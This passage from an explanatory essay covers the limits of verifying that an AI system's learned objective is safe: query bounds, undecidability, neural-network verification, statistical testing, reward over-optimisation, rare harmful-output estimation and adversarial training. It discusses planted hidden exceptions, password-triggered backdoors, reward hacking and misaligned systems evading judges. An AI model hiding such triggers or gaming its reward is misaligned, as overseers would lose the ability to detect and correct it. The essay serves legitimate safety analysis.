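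In the first test, all 20 features are absent. Each feature is present in exactly four of the other seven tests, and no two features have the same group of four. There are 35 such groups, enough for all 20 features. Any two features are both absent in the first test. They are both present in at least one other test, because two groups of four can't fit into seven tests without overlapping. Since the groups differ but have the same size, each feature is also present in some test without the other. Gyula Katona, and independently Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer, proved in 1973 that seven tests are enough for at most 15 features, so 20 features need at least eight.

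The total number of features has little effect on the number of tests needed. The same construction with 20 tests covers all pairs among 92,378 features. Lee and colleagues report that, in general, if an objective depends on only k of n features, the worst-case certificate grows with the logarithm of n. It grows much faster with k, because any k features have to take all their combinations of values, which requires at least 2ᵏ tests. For flaws that depend on three of the 20 features, 69 tests are enough, since 69 random tests miss fewer than one of the 9,120 combinations on average, so some set of 69 misses none. For flaws that depend on all 20, the overseer needs all 1,048,576 tests.

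Whether a small k is a reasonable assumption depends on where the flaws come from. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in several kinds of software and found none that needed more than six conditions at once. Those flaws were accidental, whereas someone who deliberately plants an exception can make it depend on as many features as they like.

Small changes to the class can also matter a great deal, as in this example adapted from a proof by Lee and colleagues. Suppose the robot should keep the parcel if at least one of five warning signs is complete. A sign is complete when all four of its features are present, and each of the 20 features belongs to exactly one sign. If the overseer knows that the learned rule also consists of at most five signs, though perhaps different ones, 25 tests are enough. For each sign, one test has only its four features present, and four more tests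 each remove one of those features.

If the learned rule could have a sixth sign, the overseer needs at least 1,024 tests. The sixth sign could require 15 features, leaving out one from each of the original five signs. It would then change the robot's behaviour only when exactly those 15 features are present. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to choose which five features to leave out, and each resulting rule needs its own test.

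### Systems with memory

The delivery robot responds only to its current situation. If a system remembers earlier inputs, an exception can depend on those too.

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. Moore proved that no experiment can identify a machine if its maximum number of states is unknown. For any experiment of 1,000 inputs, some other machine would have given the same outputs, because it has enough extra states to count to 1,000 before behaving differently. The second premise of the argument therefore holds for experiments of any length.

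Finitely many queries can prove equivalence when the number of states is bounded. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives a procedure, the W-method, that proves a machine behaves exactly as its design requires. The method needs a design with n states and no redundant ones, a reliable way to reset the machine, and a guarantee that the machine has at most m states.

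1. For each state of the design, find a sequence of inputs that leads there from the start. Keep these sequences, and also extend each one by every possible input.
2. Find a set W of input sequences that tells the states of the design apart, so that any two states produce different outputs for at least one sequence in W.
3. Reset the machine, then run a sequence from step 1, then any sequence of up to m − n further inputs, then a sequence from W. Do this for every combination and compare the outputs with the design.

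Suppose a delivery robot's hatch is either locked or unlocked. Entering the code always produces a beep and unlocks the hatch. If the hatch is unlocked, pulling the handle opens it, and it locks again afterwards. If it is locked, pulling the handle does nothing. Step 1 gives five sequences: no input, code, pull, code-code and code-pull. A single pull tells the two states apart, so W contains only that. If the machine has at most two states, passing five tests proves that it matches the design.

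The method works because the design's states produce different outputs, so the tests from step 1 already reach at least n different states of the machine. At most m − n states are left, and the machine can reach any of them with at most m − n further inputs. For the hatch, each extra state roughly doubles the number of tests. The method takes 10,235 tests if the machine could have ten extra states, and about 10.5 million if it could have twenty. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable because a machine with about ten extra states could misbehave only after one particular sequence of ten inputs. There are 1,024 such sequences, and a test that starts from a reset can cover only one of them.

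Given such a bound, testers can use the W-method to answer the equivalence queries in Angluin's procedure for learning automata, so no one has to spot a proposal's errors by inspection. For a language model, a bound exists but is too large to be useful. A model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs.

### Polynomials

Some classes with infinitely many inputs and members still allow short certificates. If two rewards are polynomials of degree at most 3 in a car's speed and they agree at four speeds, they agree at every speed, because their difference can't have more than three zeros unless it is zero everywhere. With 20 variables instead of one, a certificate needs 1,771 well-chosen points, one for each coefficient.

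A single random point does almost as well. Suppose a tester draws each variable at random from S possible values. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which several researchers found independently around 1980, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at that point with probability at most d/S. With degree 3 and a million possible values, one evaluation misses a difference at most three times in a million. The randomness comes from the tester, so this bound holds even if an adversary chose the polynomials, as long as they didn't know which point would be drawn. The test requires exact values, because noise in the answers may hide a small difference.

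With yes-or-no features, S is 2 and the lemma gives no useful bound for degrees of 2 or more. A related result guarantees that a difference of degree d shows up in at least a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of all situations. A flaw that depends on two features has degree at most 2, so it affects at least a quarter of the robot's situations. The hidden exception has degree 20 and affects one situation in 1,048,576. Assuming a low degree is therefore another way of assuming that there are no rare exceptions.

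### Reading the program

Agarwal's theorem about queries doesn't account for an overseer who can read a system's code or weights. The paper defines a checking procedure as something that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes the procedure sees only the system's answers. In the threshold example, anyone who can read the threshold can compare it with 0.05. Agarwal claims the theorem would hold even if P were equal to NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. But in that case a program could read a network's weights and quickly decide whether any input in a given region breaks a given rule, so the theorem can't hold for procedures that read weights.

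Reading a program's code also has limits. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide a semantic property for every program, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains the reason with a gatekeeper who reads programs and must block any that would open a safe. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then opens the safe. The new program is safe if and only if M never stops. A gatekeeper who could recognise every safe program could therefore tell whether any program ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, because a program could run the algorithm on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

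The difficulty arises even with simple code. One of Pérez-Acle's programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Since the conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, the overseer could run the program for a very long time without seeing anything wrong.

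Pérez-Acle proves that for a rule of the form "never do this", violations can always be proved but compliance sometimes cannot. If the rule is "never open the safe" and a program opens it, running the program for long enough proves the violation. For "every customer eventually gets an answer", neither compliance nor violation always has a finite proof. An overseer who must show a counterexample or concede may therefore find a customer who will never get an answer and still be unable to prove it, because the answer might come after the overseer stops watching.

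Longer rulebooks don't solve the problem either. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches a rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook is sound, it contains no such certificate, so the program searches forever and is safe without being certified. A second rulebook could certify it by adding that the first one is sound, but the second would then fail to certify a similar program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly proves that any fixed, sound verifier misses compliant cases above some level of complexity, measured by the length of each case's shortest description.

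### Fixed networks are finite

Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, or from restricting developers to programs that are easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of verifying arbitrary systems afterwards. Pérez-Acle adds that a gatekeeper can misjudge some programs, as long as it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones.

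Rice's theorem also does not apply to an ordinary neural network, because the network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues point out that if its input has L bits, an overseer could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. This is feasible for the delivery robot, which has 20 features, but a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels would require about 10²³⁶ tests. Agarwal agrees that the theorem does not cover language models with a fixed context window and finite precision.

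Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this reply works for only one system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no general method can certify a safety property across all possible finite machines. An overseer who has to accept or reject one trained network doesn't need such a method, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that a single fixed structure can be checked. The objection matters for systems that rewrite themselves, because the overseer's acceptance covers only the version they examined.

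A finite problem can still take too long to solve in practice. Suppose the gatekeeper only needs to know whether a program opens the safe within its first T steps. Running the program for T steps gives the answer. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program. If it finished early, a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. A machine with m bits of memory can go through 2ᵐ states before it repeats one, so the time needed to check it can grow exponentially with memory.

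All these proofs rely on programs that someone designed to defeat the checker. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such cases were not typical and that a short test run was usually right. Trained networks are neither random nor deliberately designed to defeat a checker, so we can't infer from either result how hard they are to check.

### What it costs to check a network

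Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The standard question about such a network is whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. This question is in NP, because anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network. The opposite question, whether the region is free of counterexamples, is in coNP. A counterexample is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but there may be no equally short proof that it is safe. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the same observation about AI policies in general, and finds that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means as hard as any problem in coNP.

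Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the network question is NP-complete. The question is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For inputs of 0 and 1, the formula 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) computes "x or y or z". A network built from these formulas outputs 1 exactly when its input solves the puzzle, and a few extra units can handle inputs between 0 and 1. A method that could quickly decide whether the network ever outputs 1 could therefore quickly decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

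Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the question is NP-complete even for networks with four units per layer. They also consider a network that repeatedly receives its own output as its next input, roughly as happens when a neural controller steers a machine through many time steps. If the number of repetitions is part of the question and written in binary, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, and without a limit on repetitions it is undecidable. Großmann cites a 2026 result that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. He stresses, however, that results like these concern the worst case.

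NP-completeness doesn't by itself mean that checking takes exponential time. To draw that conclusion, computer scientists usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), built on an algorithm that one of its internal models had found. Most of the limits in this section never depended on the hypothesis:

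| Claim | Basis | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the flawless delivery robot by queries takes 1,048,576 tests | Counting rivals | Proved |
| No algorithm recognises every safe program | The halting problem | Proved |
| A checker that is always right about the first T steps sometimes needs about T steps | Programs that consult the checker | Proved |
| No polynomial-time method checks every repeated network, if the number of repetitions is in binary | NEXP-completeness | Proved |
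| No polynomial-time method checks every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Conjecture |
| Every method for checking ReLU networks takes exponential time in the worst case | Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer supported |

Agarwal's theorem about ReLU networks still stands, because it assumes only that P and NP differ. The refutation also doesn't automatically give a faster way to check networks. Translating a question about a network into 3-SAT can produce a puzzle with far more variables than the network has units, which can cancel the gain. Even a running time that grows more slowly than exponentially can be far too long. If a puzzle with n variables took 2^√n steps, one with 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

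### Solvers that prove there is no counterexample

In practice, programs called solvers can often answer the question for a particular network. They reason about whole regions of inputs instead of trying inputs one at a time, so the first premise of the finite-budget argument doesn't apply to them.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One ReLU unit receives x − y, another receives y − x, and the network adds their outputs. We want to know whether the total can exceed 1.5. A quick method, *interval bound propagation*, tracks only the range of each unit. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the total between 0 and 2 and can't rule out a violation. A complete solver splits the problem into cases. If x is at least y, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and the total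 is y − x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so when the solver finds no violation, it has proved that none exists.

With r units there are up to 2ʳ cases, because each unit is either active or inactive. Solvers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN use range calculations to discard many cases at once. If the region is small, most units stay in one state throughout it and few cases remain, so the size of the region can matter as much as the size of the network.

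Agarwal tried interval bounds on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units that was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified boxes that covered up to 49% of the region but failed on those that covered 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation that a sound and tractable method has to miss some aligned systems. But the network had only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the region, in which case the method was right not to certify the whole region. A complete solver could have determined whether it does, since the network is so small.

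Katz and colleagues first applied their solver, Reluplex, to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units. By 2022, the annual competition for network verifiers included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties to be verified covered only small changes to particular images. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights. Agarwal considers exact verification practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers, and lists how strong a guarantee is possible for current language models as an open question.

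Solvers also need the rule in a formal language. In the standard format, which Bournez and colleagues describe, the user defines a region of inputs and a region of forbidden outputs with linear inequalities. "Brake if the distance sensor reads less than 10 metres" fits this format easily, but "Don't hit pedestrians" doesn't, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Users therefore often ask whether the network gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given photo. A positive answer proves that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong.

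If both objectives were explicit reward networks, a solver could check whether any input makes their outputs differ by more than ε. That would answer an equivalence query with a proof, but it requires a network that already encodes the intended objective.

Melo and colleagues need something similar for a simpler safeguard they propose, which runs a judge function on every output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output has the judge's approval, without anyone having to verify the network. But the network's learned objective may still be wrong, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part.

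### Synthesis from counterexamples

When a formal specification exists, a solver can act as the overseer in a complete counterexample-or-concede exchange. Programmers call this *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a method that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006. One program proposes a candidate that fits all the counterexamples so far, and a solver looks for an input on which the candidate violates the specification. If the solver finds one, it adds that input to the counterexamples and the first program proposes a new candidate. The exchange ends when the solver proves that no such input exists.

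Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification is that the result must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. Each candidate has the form "return x if x ≥ y + c, otherwise return y", where c is a whole number from −5 to 5.

The first proposal is c = 5. The solver finds the counterexample x = 3 and y = 0, for which the program returns 0 instead of 3. This rules out 4 as well as 5, since x has to be at least c for the program to return 3. The next proposal is c = 3, and the solver finds the counterexample x = 1 and y = 0, which leaves only values up to 1. The third proposal is c = 1. This program could fail only by returning x when y is larger, or y when x is larger. The first would require x ≥ y + 1 and x < y, and the second would require x < y + 1 and x > y. No whole numbers satisfy either pair of conditions, so the solver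 has proved that the program is correct for all whole numbers. The value c = 0 would also be correct, since it gives the same result for every input.

After two counterexamples, the solver's concession is as strong as a mathematical proof, although neither program has tried more than a handful of numbers. It proves only that the result meets the specification. If we had forgotten to require that the result equal x or y, and had allowed other kinds of programs, the solver could just as easily have proved that a program returning |x| + |y| was correct.

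## What passing a sample of tests shows

A solver needs a formal specification and a network small enough to analyse. Most overseers have neither, so they run the system on a sample of inputs and look for mistakes. Passing the sample can support the claim that two objectives are *approximately equivalent*, meaning here that they disagree with probability at most ε on a random input from a stated distribution. It can't prove that they are exactly equivalent without assumptions about the hypothesis class.

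### Three thousand tests for one failure in a thousand

Suppose a system fails on a share ε of inputs or more. It passes one random test with probability at most 1 − ε, and it passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is never more than e^(−εn), which is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The overseer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about three million to rule out one in a million. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of tests much less, from about 3,000 to about 4,600 for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 tests support the same claim about a language model as about a delivery robot.

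Even a system that fails on one input in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests. An overseer who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 tests for the same guarantee.

The 95% is not the probability that an accepted system is good. Suppose 1,000 systems are tested, of which 900 fail on one input in a thousand and 100 never fail. After 3,000 tests each, about 45 of the bad systems pass along with all 100 good ones, so about 31% of the accepted systems are bad.

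### Testing one proposal after another

Anyone who checks random cases in place of an equivalence query, as Angluin suggested, has to allow for repeated proposals. A developer whose proposal fails will revise it and try again, and each wrong proposal could pass by luck. If each of 20 wrong proposals has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Angluin therefore makes the tests stricter each time. The first proposal may pass wrongly with probability δ/2, the second with probability δ/4, and the i-th with probability δ/2ⁱ. These allowances never add up to more than δ, however many proposals there are. Putting δ/2ⁱ in place of δ in the earlier bound gives the number of tests for the i-th proposal:

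(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 3,689 tests, and each later one needs about 693 more than the one before. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) adds up these terms to show that the total grows with the square of the number of proposals. Ten proposals take about 68,000 tests. If the developer knows in advance that there will be at most ten, sharing δ equally among them reduces the total to about 53,000.

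The result meets the *probably approximately correct* standard, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted proposal is wrong on less than a fraction ε of inputs. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) contrasts this with learning from true equivalence queries, where the final proposal must be exactly right.

Angluin shows that approximate identification can be much easier than exact identification, using the class in which exactly one of 2ⁿ situations is the exception. The number of random cases needed for approximate identification grows only in proportion to n. For n = 20 and the same ε and δ, about 34,000 cases are enough, while exact identification can take over a million queries. Approximate identification takes fewer because the learner doesn't have to find the exception. If the exception turns up in the sample,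 the learner names it. Otherwise, the learner names any situation not in the sample, because a situation missing from so large a sample is probably rare.

### The robot passes 10,000 tests

Suppose an overseer tests the delivery robot, which may have a single hidden exception, in 10,000 different situations chosen at random from the 1,048,576 possible ones. If the exception exists, the chance of finding it is just under 1%. An overseer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the exception existed should lower that to 49.8% if the robot passes every test.

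The same result is good evidence for approximate equivalence, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If all situations are equally common, the flawed robot fails about once in a million, so approximate equivalence holds for it as well as for the flawless robot.

To have a 95% chance of meeting the exception, the overseer would have to try 996,148 different situations. If the overseer draws situations at random without tracking repeats, reaching the same chance takes about 3.1 million tests, three times as many as trying every situation once.

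### Where tests and real use differ

The bound holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates with 100 variants each, and the template alone determines whether the system fails. The overseer has in effect run 30 tests, and passing them all rules out only failure rates above about 10%. Tests also lose their value if a developer sees them, revises the system, and then reuses them. Angluin's method avoids this by drawing new cases for every proposal.

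When wording does matter, results on a few variants of a prompt are poor evidence about the rest. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each and estimated how often other models would comply. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for the worst paraphrase.

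A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, the model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The bound still holds if the overseer samples both prompts and answers as they occur in use. But it covers the overall failure rate, and one good answer to a prompt does not show that the model will always answer that prompt well.

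The limit on the failure rate also requires inputs to come from the same distribution in testing as in use. If no input becomes more than 20 times as common in use, the failure rate can rise at most 20-fold, so a limit of one in a thousand becomes 2%. There is no limit for inputs that never occur in testing. The CoinRun agent, for example, could have passed any number of tests on levels with the coin at the far right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training to minimise the largest shortfall on any level rules out this kind of failure, provided the training comes close enough to its optimum.

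People can shift the distribution on purpose. A thief who discovers the delivery robot's exception can try to trigger it every day, and a rate of one in a million then no longer predicts how often it will occur.

Verdicts must be correct too. If a judge overlooks half of all failures at random, the overseer needs twice as many tests, but no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge always overlooks. False alarms matter more as the target gets stricter. A judge who wrongly objects once in a million tests on average would have a 95% chance of rejecting a flawless system in a run of three million. Angell and colleagues, who used language models as judges, acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system might evade them.

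The value of ε also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. Suppose a robot leaves one parcel in a thousand in the rain, which costs $5, and injures someone once in a million deliveries, which costs $10 million. The wet parcels cost half a cent per delivery on average, and the injuries cost $10. A run of 3,000 tests would probably reveal the wet parcels, but would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing an injury.

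### A billion uses

A very low failure rate can still mean many failures if enough people use the system.

| Failure rate | Tests needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Average number of failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A billion uses is realistic for a popular model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, ChatGPT receives a billion messages in less than ten hours, and a failure that occurs once in a million messages happens about 2,500 times a day.

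For a 95% chance of no failure in a billion uses, a system's failure rate must be no higher than about one in 20 billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58 billion tests. At any scale of deployment, the overseer would need to run about 58 times as many tests as there will be uses, so random testing is impractical for a widely used system that must never fail.

### Training on a reward that passed its tests

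A developer may test a reward model on a language model's ordinary responses, find very few errors, and then train the language model to score highly. The training changes which responses the language model produces, making those that the reward model overrates more common.

*Best-of-N sampling* shows the effect without any training. The language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model is right about 99.9% of responses but gives its highest scores to the other 0.1%, which are useless. The developer then gets a useless response 0.1% of the time with N = 1, 63% of the time with N = 1,000, and more than 99% of the time with N = 5,000. The reward model's error rate on responses before selection is 0.1% in every case.

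Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method of choosing responses can avoid the problem entirely if it has to rely on the reward model. They measure the reward model's error by its average squared error ε² on responses from the original model. They compare the method's result with a better policy, and use a number C for how much more often that policy gives its responses than the original model does. If the better policy always gives one particular response, which the original model gives once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000. In the worst case, the true reward falls short of the better policy's by at least

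¼ √(C · ε²).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε² is 0.0001, so the typical error is 0.01. With C = 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25. The shortfall can be this large because the reward model can be completely wrong about the one response that matters. An error of 1 on a response that occurs once in 10,000 tries adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error.

In experiments with school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that raising N at first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the reward model's scores stayed high. They also give a method that limits how far the chosen answers can depart from what the original model usually produces, and prove that its results do not get worse as N grows.

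Developers who train on a reward often do something similar by penalising the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. The trained model can then behave like the original almost all the time and collect a huge mistaken reward on the few remaining occasions. If it gains a million points once in 10,000 responses, its average reward rises by 100 points, although its responses are no better than before.

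Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can improve true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the quality of the response. In their tests, the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

Policy gradient, the standard kind of training, makes high-scoring responses more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that reward model errors on responses the original model almost never gives have a negligible effect, because training hardly ever encounters them. Some errors even help, since training can move on to good responses sooner if the reward model underrates mediocre ones. A rare error is therefore dangerous only if optimisation reaches it, and best-of-N sampling with a large N can reach errors that training would miss.

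The overseer could retest the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes further and retrains the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to the original comparisons that resemble what the policy now produces. This significantly improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting the old comparisons can't supply human judgments about responses unlike any in the original data.

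### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have tried to estimate very small failure rates without running millions of tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave small transformers with one, two or four layers random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings. They estimated how often a particular token would be a model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

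One approach was *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event more common in testing and then corrects the failure count to match. If a robot fails only in the rain and the tester makes rain ten times as common as it really is, each failure counts as a tenth of a failure. Another approach split the network's internal activity just before the output into two parts for each input, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across inputs. This produced 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,536 inputs.

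Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches were better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Methods that don't need to find such an input could therefore be valuable for hidden exceptions as long as their assumptions hold, but someone who plants an exception may well violate an assumption of independence.

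Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and tokens. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and estimated a probability of zero, which an overseer could easily mistake for safety. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton had adjusted them all with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

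Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages whose probabilities are easy to estimate. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The method starts from a distribution fitted to the network's internal activity and moves gradually towards activity that produces the token. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered, and some were far too low because the fitted distribution was inaccurate for extreme cases. It scored best or nearly best when over- and underestimates counted equally, but recombination did better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit, because it tended to overestimate.

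Angell and colleagues estimate how often a full-sized model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no harmful answers. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, which is too few to confirm a probability as low as one in eight million.

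Liu and colleagues' method does not need an unsafe model. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading for harm and drop some of the others. They weight the answers so that the final estimate is correct on average, even if they misjudge which ones will turn out to be harmful. With 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, their average estimates for three kinds of harmful request were off from the reference values by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. They also tested a small story-writing model on a much rarer event, with a probability of about one in 80,000. The best versions of their method were within about 5% when averaged over 40 runs, but single runs varied by more than the estimate itself, so an overseer who ran the method once could be far off.

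To predict failures in deployment, an overseer also has to consider prompts that nobody has tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p of a harmful answer for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest values. The method assumes that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, −ln p is 16 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 8 for the riskiest of 1,000, so it should be about 4 for 10,000 prompts and 2 for 100,000. The highest probability of a harmful answer then rises from one in nine million to 0.03%, 2% and 14%.

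When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. They assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, though they noted that attackers might adapt.

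A hidden exception could make such a forecast wrong even without an attacker. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password, prompts without it may all have a negligible probability of harm. The ten highest probabilities among those prompts then give no indication of what the model does when someone types the password.

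## Searching for counterexamples and training on them

Random testing waits for failures to turn up. An overseer can also go looking for them, by trying inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, and the developer can then train the system on whatever the search finds. *Adversarial training* repeats this as a loop:

1. A searcher, who may be a person or a program, looks for inputs on which the system does the wrong thing.
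2. The developer adds these inputs, with the right answers, to the training data.
3. The developer retrains the system.
4. The searcher attacks the new version. The loop ends when a search finds nothing in the time allowed.

For image classifiers, the searcher is usually a program that looks for a small change δ to each training image x. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the standard form:

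min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), where no δᵢ is larger than ε.

Here f is the network's early layers, g is its later layers, θ is the weights of both, y is the right answer, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner maximum is the search, and the outer minimum is the retraining.

Counterexample-guided synthesis has the same structure as adversarial training but ends with a proof. In adversarial training, the overseer only infers from a failed search that no counterexample exists, or at least that none will ever come up. This inference requires a searcher at least as good at finding counterexamples as anything the system will later meet. Suppose 20 testers attack a system for four 40-hour weeks, a total of 3,200 hours, and find nothing. If a million users then spend one minute each trying to break it, they put in about five times as much effort.

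Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discuss an inference in Google DeepMind's plan for preventing misuse: if the company's own testers can't get a model to cause harm, outsiders can't either. They call this a "naive argument", because a real attacker may try much harder. They suggest giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with looser ones. This helps more against attackers who do the same things for longer than against attackers with different ideas.

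### Networks with perfect test scores

Two studies from the late 2010s show how much the verdict on a system can depend on the method used to search for counterexamples. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) studied recurrent networks, then the usual networks for text. Such a network reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. They wanted a finite automaton that accepts and rejects the same strings as the network, so they used Angluin's method for learning automata, with the network as the teacher. Running the network on a string answers a membership query. To answer an equivalence query, they had to search for a string on which the network and the proposed automaton disagree.

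To find a counterexample, Weiss and colleagues grouped the network's memory states into a few clusters and built a second, rough automaton from them. If the rough automaton and the proposed one disagree about a string, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running the network on that string shows which. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the researchers split a cluster to make the rough automaton more accurate and compare again. The search therefore concentrates on strings where there is some reason to expect the proposed automaton to differ from the network.

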